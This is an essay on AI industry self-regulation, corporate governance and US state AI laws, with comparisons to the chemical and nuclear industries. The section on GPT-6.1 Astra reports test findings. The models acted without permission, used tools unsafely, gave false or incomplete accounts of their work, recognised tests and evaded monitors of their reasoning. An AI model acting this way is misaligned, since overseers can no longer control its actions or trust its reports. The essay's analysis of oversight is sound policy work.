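In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish one company from another. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. It had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, for example, but let them choose by how much.

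Members assessed their own progress and reported it to the association, with no outside check required. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so. A board member called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used the toxic emissions reports that American factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and collected data on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and branch of the industry.

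The companies in Responsible Care were larger and better known than those outside it, and they polluted more than similar companies that weren't members. King and Lenox suggest that heavy polluters had the most to gain from belonging to a respectable program, which could offer some protection if something went wrong.

Members did not improve faster after joining, and in some of the statistical models they improved significantly more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, but that test relied only on the few firms that joined or left after 1990. The safest conclusion is that the programme did not speed up its members' progress. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

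The industry could still point to a success, since its total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. But after 1990 non-members began improving faster, while members continued at about their earlier pace. Someone who looked only at the members' falling emissions would have credited Responsible Care with an improvement that was also happening outside it.

### Nuclear operators with inspectors and insurers

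In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Within a year the companies that ran American nuclear plants had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a budget of $11 million a year, according to Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) gives the fullest account of how INPO worked. The title refers to the operators' belief that another accident at the worst-run plant could close all the others.

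INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced people on loan from other operators. The team grades the plant and discusses its faults privately with the company's chief executive. The chief executives of all the companies then meet at a conference where everyone knows who has done badly. James Ellis, a retired admiral who used to run INPO, attributes its success to this peer pressure, its independence and the effect of its grades on insurance rates.

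Insurance gave the operators a direct reason to cooperate. Under American law, if an accident costs more than a plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all the other reactors have to contribute. Jack Devanney, an engineer who writes about nuclear power, claims that INPO membership is voluntary only in theory, because a plant outside it would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

INPO could also turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can close a plant. King and Lenox recount that INPO twice showed its assessments to the NRC, and that one case ended in a shutdown order. In 1987 the NRC closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, INPO told the owner's board that the plan to fix the plant was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

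American reactors became much more reliable. In 1980 the average reactor shut down automatically about seven times a year because something had gone wrong, and by the late 1990s it did so less than once a year. Rees gives INPO much of the credit, and Wolak and Taylor, two economists who compared nuclear regulation with financial regulation, also praise its monitoring and incentives. But every American operator joined, so nobody can compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did, and the NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island. The system could still miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel on top of the reactor, leaving only a thin inner lining.

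Unlike companies in most industries, INPO's members were also mostly local monopolies selling electricity at regulated prices. A company that spent more on safety therefore did not lose its customers to one that spent less. In the terms of the payoff table, a company that was cautious alone lost far less than an AI developer would.

### What AI companies promised governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, with no penalties for breaking them. They promised, among other things, to let outsiders attack their models before release, protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024.

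Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided each commitment into specific actions and searched public material for evidence that a company had taken them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have good security. But companies have little reason to keep a promise if they cannot check whether their rivals are keeping it too.

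The commitments made in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies, and later four more, agreed to publish a safety framework before a summit in Paris the following February. Each was to set thresholds for intolerable risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them. Only twelve of the twenty had published a framework by December 2025, ten months after the deadline. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft in time for the summit and promised to finish it within three months, but took six months to do so.

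In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling, Malcolm Murray and colleagues assessed these twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Most frameworks did not specify which capabilities would lead the company to stop development, although this was one of the main things the companies had agreed to do in Seoul.

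The Future of Life Institute scores companies' conduct as well as their policies. For the December 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public material and answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−. No company scored above a D on its plans for controlling AI more capable than people. The institute organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so it is not a neutral judge, but its ranking resembles those of the other studies.

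These scores measure how much companies promised and how much evidence they published, but they cannot show whether a company would keep a promise if doing so meant losing its market position. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to keep such a promise.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's 2023 framework resembled the rules for biology laboratories, where more dangerous work requires stricter precautions. The company would pause training if a model became dangerous before the right safeguards were in place. Part of the framework worked as intended. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it released the model under stricter security and stronger filters. About a week earlier, though, it had narrowed its requirement to protect against theft by its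 own employees.

The Anthropic policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 removed the general pledge to pause. It allows for a delay only if Anthropic's leaders think both that the company is ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Anthropic also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take. In place of the old pledge, it promised regular reports on the risks of its models and a public list of safety goals.

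Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time magazine that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors went ahead. Anthropic argued that the least careful developers would then set the pace, and that it could no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that no company could reach the highest level of security without help.

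Critics replied that a pledge to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic had known in 2023 that it would have competitors. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, thought the change showed that methods for assessing risk were falling behind the technology. He welcomed the reports but worried that, without a fixed threshold, danger might increase gradually without ever triggering a warning.

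Anthropic's reasoning fits the payoff table, in which a company gets nothing for being cautious alone. The company was probably right that a long pause by one developer would have achieved little. But that is also an argument against making the pledge in the first place, and for more than two years the pledge had helped Anthropic with recruits, customers and legislators. Other companies had protected themselves in advance. Since April 2025, for example, OpenAI's framework had allowed it to relax its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable ones.

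After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still halted some of its training that August. But it kept the freedom to decide when the benefits of a pause outweighed the drawbacks, which the original promise was supposed to take away.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and to use it in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so. The model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing difficult tasks. But according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, in internal tests it sometimes continued without asking the user for permission, or used outside tools when this was unsafe. It was also more deceptive, and in some tests it gave a false account of what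 it had done.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off, and that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and describing its work to the user. The trade-off was partly technical, because an agent that pushes through obstacles may also push through a restriction. OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls "model laziness", in which a model gives up before finishing a task. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that the company would look for the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

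OpenAI sacrificed a more capable product that it had nearly finished, but it lost less commercially than it might seem. GPT-6 Astra had gone on sale only that month, so OpenAI still had a strong model to sell. Businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did, so the safety test also measured the product's quality. The break-in at Hugging Face and OpenAI's second training pause had also put the company under unusual scrutiny, and another scandal would have been expensive.

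Fifty days after the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to GPT-6 Astra. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, reports the company's claim that the new model beat the old one by 5.2 points on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. Whether the September decision lasted depends on whether OpenAI had fixed the faults.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. Honest reporting was one of the two areas in which GPT-6.1 Astra had failed. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning. OpenAI said it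 had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with publishing these results but is not reassured by them. He expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he takes an unchanged score as a sign that the company is falling behind. GPT-6 Astra was also a weak baseline because, according to Mint, Britain's AI Security Institute had found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

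The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra still counts in OpenAI's favour, because most companies would have found it easy to release the model with a warning. But Jain described a judgement about a trade-off rather than a published threshold, so outsiders cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same standard or a lower one.

### When a promise is likely to hold

Companies' safety promises are weakest when outsiders can't check whether they have been kept. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024, the month OpenAI dissolved the team doing this research, Fortune reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Nobody outside the company could see how it was using its chips. By contrast, anyone can see whether a company has published a safety report, and outsiders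 noticed when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

Exposing a company's broken promise is not enough if the company faces no consequences. King and Lenox suspect that self-regulation needs sanctions administered by "informed outsiders", who understand the work but do not belong to the industry. The NRC filled this role in the nuclear industry, and Rees called it a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". In a later essay from the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King adds that pressure from campaigners can also discipline members, and that effective programmes need a forum for changing their rules. Anthropic was therefore not wrong to revise its framework as it learned more, but the weakness was that it could release itself from its own promise. California's law makes published frameworks binding, but companies can still rewrite them.

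Whether a company keeps a safety promise probably depends most on how much it would lose by acting alone. OpenAI lost some weeks of sales by shelving a model, while Anthropic thought it would lose its place among the leading developers if it began an open-ended pause. This suggests that companies will usually keep promises to publish reports, run tests and delay a faulty product, even without much enforcement. They are unlikely to keep a promise to stop while their rivals continue, unless the rivals have to stop too or breaking the promise would hurt them more than falling behind. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so it creates neither condition.

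The evidence here covers only two industries and two decisions. The nuclear operators had inspections, insurers, a regulator and little competition at the same time, so it is impossible to tell which of these were necessary. Like the nuclear operators, frontier developers could all face restrictions after a serious accident at one company, so each has a reason to want the others inspected.

Inspection may be getting harder, however. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits, told AP in December that understanding why models behave as they do was becoming harder. An inspector may mistakenly pass a model that can recognise a test, and the company may not know that the model should have failed. In the example of the two developers, a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 30% made rushing worthwhile again, although the penalty had not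 changed.

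## Boards, charters and the state officials who oversee them

A company can change a safety policy that it wrote itself. Some founders have tried to guard against this by putting a safety mission into the company's legal structure and letting people without a financial stake overrule its managers.

In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint the chief executive and owe duties to the company and its shareholders. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated mission, and a state attorney general can take them to court if they neglect it. When a nonprofit controls a business, the nonprofit's board also chooses the business's directors.

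A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter, the founding document it files with a state, names a public purpose. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are both incorporated, directors must balance profit against that purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Directors may therefore put safety ahead of profit, but a member of the public harmed by an unsafe model cannot sue under this duty to make them do so. A company can also give up the status. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation, had done so by May 2024.

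### Why OpenAI's board could not remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. It needed more money for computing than donors would give, so in 2019 it created a business that could take investment, with a cap on what each investor could earn. The nonprofit's board kept control of the business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

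On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors had removed as chair, resigned the same day.

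Investors pressed the board to reverse Altman's dismissal. On 20 November Microsoft said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research team. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board reinstated both men and then resigned. Sutskever also signed and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former treasury secretary, joined him.

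The board had the legal power to remove Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion, although Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But the directors did not control the staff or computers that OpenAI needed to operate. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and that sale was at risk while Altman was out. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computers and had a licence to its technology, so the staff could have continued much the same research at Microsoft, with no nonprofit overseeing them. If the directors had held out, they might have been left in charge of a company with hardly any employees. OpenAI's staff had the same bargaining power that Google's staff had used against a military contract, but they used it against the people responsible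 for OpenAI's mission.

The directors' silence weakened their position, because employees had no reason to give up money for an accusation that nobody would explain. Toner said in May 2024, six months after Altman returned, that he had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about safety processes. WilmerHale found that the dismissal had not arisen from concerns about product safety, so the crisis is an imperfect test of whether a board could stop a dangerous model. A board with evidence of a specific danger might have kept the support of more employees.

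### How two attorneys general changed the restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to make its business a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control. The company wanted to raise far more capital, and investors in its latest funding round could ask for their money back if it did not convert within two years.

Twelve former employees filed a court brief against the plan. Former staff, law professors and AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, wrote an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California charities, also campaigned against the plan. None of these groups could block it, but the two attorneys general could try to. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. A petition published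 by the San Francisco Foundation argued that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also had jurisdiction because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets in his state.

OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. OpenAI changed the plan after "engagement and prompting" from Jennings and Bonta, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI also credited its discussions with both offices and what it had heard from civic leaders. Jennings had begun her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the open letter, so the letter did not prompt the review. The campaigners may still have influenced what she and Bonta demanded. Ten days after the announcement, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Bonta and defended the revised restructuring as a way to pursue its mission against competitors that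 seek private gain.

Bonta was pressing OpenAI about children's safety at the same time. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) describes his talks with Altman after a lawsuit alleged that ChatGPT had guided a teenager to suicide. The agreement he signed that October commits OpenAI to keep reducing risks to teenagers.

These are its main terms, from the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), most of which Delaware also required:

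- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company, but he can attend its board meetings and see its papers.
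- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in who controls the company or in the company's mission.

The rule about considering only the mission is much stricter than the ordinary duty to balance profit and purpose. But Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 with Altman as a member (OpenAI, 2024). He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent and gave it authority to delay releases. The attorneys general made these powers harder to remove, since OpenAI must notify them before it significantly changes the committee's authority.

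The foundation's control is vulnerable because it depends on a special class of shares that its own board may decide to give up. Most of its directors also sat on the company's board. California required annual training to remind them that they owe their duties to the mission, and the company's own compliance chief helps provide that training. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", since there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's failed attempt to replace the chief executive in 2023 supports his point.

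The agreement also did little about the outside pressures that had defeated the old board. Employees still own shares. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft keeps its rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or the arrival of artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first. If the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft again, they could still do much of the same work there.

### What the new powers have done since

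Kolter would not say in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI delayed several projects in 2026. In *Path to Astra*, it cited its safety framework and the break-in at Hugging Face as reasons for the delays to GPT-6 Astra, but did not mention the committee. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a manager, Saachi Jain, gave the reasons, quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. The committee may have insisted on these decisions in private, or the managers may have made them without it.

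In September 2026 Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher who led that work at OpenAI until 2021, joined the foundation's board and the committee. Like Kolter, he has no vote on the company's board. Delaware had required the foundation to have at least two such directors within a year. The OpenAI Foundation said the attorneys general had helped strengthen its governance.

Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The appointment shows that the foundation will accept a director who openly disagrees with the company's course. Christiano also wrote that the world should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders cannot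 judge a committee that way if it works in confidence.

Bonta has been more visible. In September he announced an investigation into the Hugging Face break-in and subpoenaed OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into the company's cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards and calling the break-in one of 80 known incidents, as CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported. He wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he objects to. OpenAI replied that he was singling it out for a problem every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,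 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The suit reportedly relies on California's laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices, which apply even to companies that never signed an agreement with the state. The 2025 agreement entitles Bonta's office to quarterly meetings with senior people at OpenAI and to timely information about its operations. Yet his office complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Fifteen states, most without such an agreement, had also demanded answers about the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The agreement does not seem to have given California much better access than those states had.

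Bonta and Jennings had the most leverage before October 2025, while OpenAI wanted their approval and had investors waiting. Now they have to find violations themselves. California can charge the foundation for outside experts only to review major transactions, such as a change of control, so monitoring safety falls to Bonta's own staff. He has been expanding their AI expertise, according to Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*.

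### Elon Musk's suit

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it about $38 million, sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity. He wanted the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit company, and make OpenAI and Microsoft hand over up to $150 billion to the nonprofit (Ruwitch, 2026). Musk also owned a competitor, xAI, so he stood to gain if OpenAI lost.

On 18 May 2026, after two hours' deliberation, a nine-person jury found that Elon Musk had waited too long to sue OpenAI. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reports that the case ended before anyone decided whether the founders had misused his donations or broken promises to him. The case therefore leaves open whether a donor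 who sues in time could hold an AI company to its charitable purpose.

Semafor reported that the verdict cleared the way for OpenAI to list its shares. In a statement from the Economic Security Project, members of EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to revisit his agreement before the listing, citing evidence that emerged in a lawsuit. The coalition has also alleged that Altman, D'Angelo and others had undisclosed stakes in Cerebras, a chip company that does business with OpenAI, according to ArcaMax. If so, D'Angelo's stake matters most, because he was one of the first members of the committee, whose authority depends on its members' independence.

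### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has always been a public benefit corporation and never had a nonprofit parent. In 2023 it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of up to five trustees who own no shares themselves. The trust holds a special class of stock whose only important right is to elect some of the directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Christiano was one of the first trustees, but left in 2024 for a government job.

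| | OpenAI Foundation | Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Power over the board | Appoints the company's directors | Appoints a share of directors that grows to a majority |
| Power over releases | Its committee can halt them | None directly |
| Financial interest | Owns a large stake in the company | Trustees own no shares |
| Who can end the arrangement | The foundation's own board, after notice to California | A large enough majority of shareholders |

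The trust appointed Jay Kreps, who ran the data company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. Its appointees became a majority of the board in April 2026, when it added Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. None of the three is known for work on AI safety. A majority could replace the chief executive, but it would face the same problem OpenAI's directors did in 2023, because Anthropic's staff own shares and could leave with him.

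Shareholders could also override the trustees. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but did not say how large. It called this a precaution in case the experiment went wrong. Critics think this power could make the trust powerless in any dispute where shareholders side with management.

Anthropic is preparing to list its shares. It would have to publish its charter and describe the trust to investors, so outsiders should learn more about how easily shareholders could overrule the trust. New shareholders could not vote out the directors whom the trust appoints, but they could sell their shares if those directors delayed a profitable model. Employees would also lose money if a dispute postponed the listing. OpenAI's staff had a similar fear about their own share sale.

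The best evidence about the trust so far comes from February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. The company's policy at the time required the board to approve changes in consultation with the trust. Either the trustees accepted the change, or consultation did not give them the power to stop it. They may well have agreed with the company's reasons.

### Quiet influence or failure under pressure

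Defenders of these structures argue that their effects are mostly invisible. A manager who knows that a committee can halt a launch will fix a model before presenting it, so the committee never has to refuse. Directors also have good reason to avoid a public fight like the one in 2023, which nearly destroyed OpenAI. Critics answer that a power nobody uses may not exist in practice, and that when OpenAI's directors did use theirs, they lost within five days.

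The absence of visible conflict is weak evidence about whether OpenAI's committee is effective or powerless. Suppose an observer thinks the two are equally likely. If an effective committee working in private has a 10% chance of clashing publicly with management in any year, and a powerless one has none, then a year without a clash lowers the probability that the committee is effective only from 50% to 47%. If OpenAI published every condition the committee imposed, an effective committee might have an 80% chance of imposing at least one in a year. A year with none would then lower the probability from 50% to 17%.

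Dated records of the committee's decisions would therefore be much more informative than its members' assurances. They could show whether it ever ordered a delay that managers opposed, and whether the managers obeyed when a competitor was about to release a stronger model. Comparing developers that have such structures with those that do not would also help. If Google and Meta delay risky models as often as OpenAI and Anthropic, the special boards probably add little. The White House accord of September 2026 also calls for board committees, so the same question may soon apply to more companies.

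OpenAI could publish such records with the commercial details removed. If it doesn't, they may come out in California's suit, where Bonta's lawyers can ask the court to order the company to hand over documents about who decided to run the tests and who could have stopped them.

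## How AI safety laws are passed in the United States

California has had a law on frontier AI since January 2026, but the state's suit against OpenAI reportedly relies on older, more general laws. In 2024 the legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have let the attorney general sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care over a dangerous model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The next year the bill's author introduced a milder one, SB 53, which Newsom signed. New York then adopted much of SB 53's text, and by December 2026 several bills were pending in Congress that would go further than either state's law.

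A California bill needs a majority in each house and the governor's signature. A two-thirds vote in each house can override a veto, but legislators have not done so for more than forty years, so in practice a bill's author has to persuade the governor too.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside groups that help write it and lobby for it. SB 1047 had three: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, linked to the organisation behind the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI; Economic Security Project Action; and Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group.

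The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down completely. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year.

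OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill. Some opponents said that safety was a matter for Congress and that companies would leave the state. Others worried that the bill might hold developers responsible for what strangers did with models they had released for anyone to download. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported it, and more than 100 current and former employees of frontier developers wrote to Newsom asking him to sign.

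Wiener weakened the bill in August, partly as Anthropic had suggested. He removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. The amended bill let the attorney general seek fines only if a violation had caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but OpenAI still opposed it.

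Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored where a company used a model, so a large model doing something trivial would face the same strict rules as one making critical decisions. But he agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

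### How SB 53 became law

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced that a group of experts would help the state work out its approach to AI. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had argued publicly against SB 1047; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

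Their final report, published in June 2025, recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that outsiders assess the risks of models, that the state collect reports of incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which had kept its own evidence of harm from the public. The experts took no position on any particular bill.

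Wiener had already introduced SB 53 as a short bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. About three weeks after the experts reported, he added requirements based on their recommendations. Newsom would then have found it awkward to reject the bill, because he had chosen the experts himself. He signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

| Measure | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | Result |
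|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Duty of reasonable care; fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation | No such duty; fines of up to $1 million per violation | Mostly dropped |
| Release of dangerous models | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No prohibition | Dropped |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Dropped |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required, though developers must disclose their use of outside evaluators | Dropped |
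| Published frameworks | Safety protocol, published with redactions | Safety framework, which large developers must publish and follow | Kept |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Kept, but slower |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees generally, including contractors | Mainly staff who work on the most serious risks | Kept, but narrower |
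| Public report with each new model | Not required in this form | Required | Added |
| Risks from models used inside the company | No regular summaries | Regular summaries sent to the state's emergency office | Added |

The maximum fine for a first violation under SB 1047 would have been around $10 million for the cheapest model the bill covered, ten times the maximum under SB 53. A company spending billions on training could have been fined hundreds of millions of dollars.

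The July 2025 version of Wiener's new bill would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote.

Newsom's published reasons for the veto do not explain why he signed SB 53. The new law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ calculations as the vetoed bill and places its heaviest duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it also leaves out the small specialised models he had worried about in 2024. He more likely signed it because it cost the companies much less, followed his own experts' advice and faced weaker opposition.

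Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, never campaigned for the new bill but came to accept it. OpenAI had asked Newsom that August to treat developers as compliant if they had signed Europe's code of practice or an agreement with the federal government. After the signing, OpenAI welcomed a provision that could let companies satisfy some state requirements by meeting federal ones. Meta called the law a positive step, while Andreessen Horowitz remained critical.

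The companies had less to lose by then because SB 53 required them to publish safety frameworks, which they had already promised to do in Seoul. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through such frameworks, even as the federal government opposed state efforts.

Encode and Economic Security Project Action sponsored both of Wiener's bills, so they brought drafting experience and a network of supporters to the second. Like the policy entrepreneurs that researchers describe, Wiener broke a large reform into smaller steps and attached one of them to something the governor had asked for. The law could not have passed without Newsom, who had used his veto to decide how strong it would be.

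SB 53 still leaves state officials much to decide. Ziosi and colleagues, including Cuéllar, argue in the report *Trust but Verify* (2026) that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the country and abroad.

### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, before California had finished with SB 53, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, written by Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes. It was closer to SB 1047 than SB 53 was. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or doing $1 billion of damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bores and Gounardes had already dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits.

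New York governors often sign a bill only after its sponsors agree to amend it in the next session. Under pressure from the technology industry, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing most of the RAISE Act with the text of California's new law, SB 53. She and the legislators agreed on a version based on SB 53, and she signed the bill in December 2025. The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and reduced the fines to $1 million and $3 million.

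Bores and Gounardes did keep some of what they wanted. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, much sooner than in California, and a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The law takes effect in January 2027. Jonathan Tam, a lawyer who has surveyed the state laws, says Connecticut has a narrower law on whistleblowers and internal risk reports. Illinois has gone further than New York by requiring outside audits.

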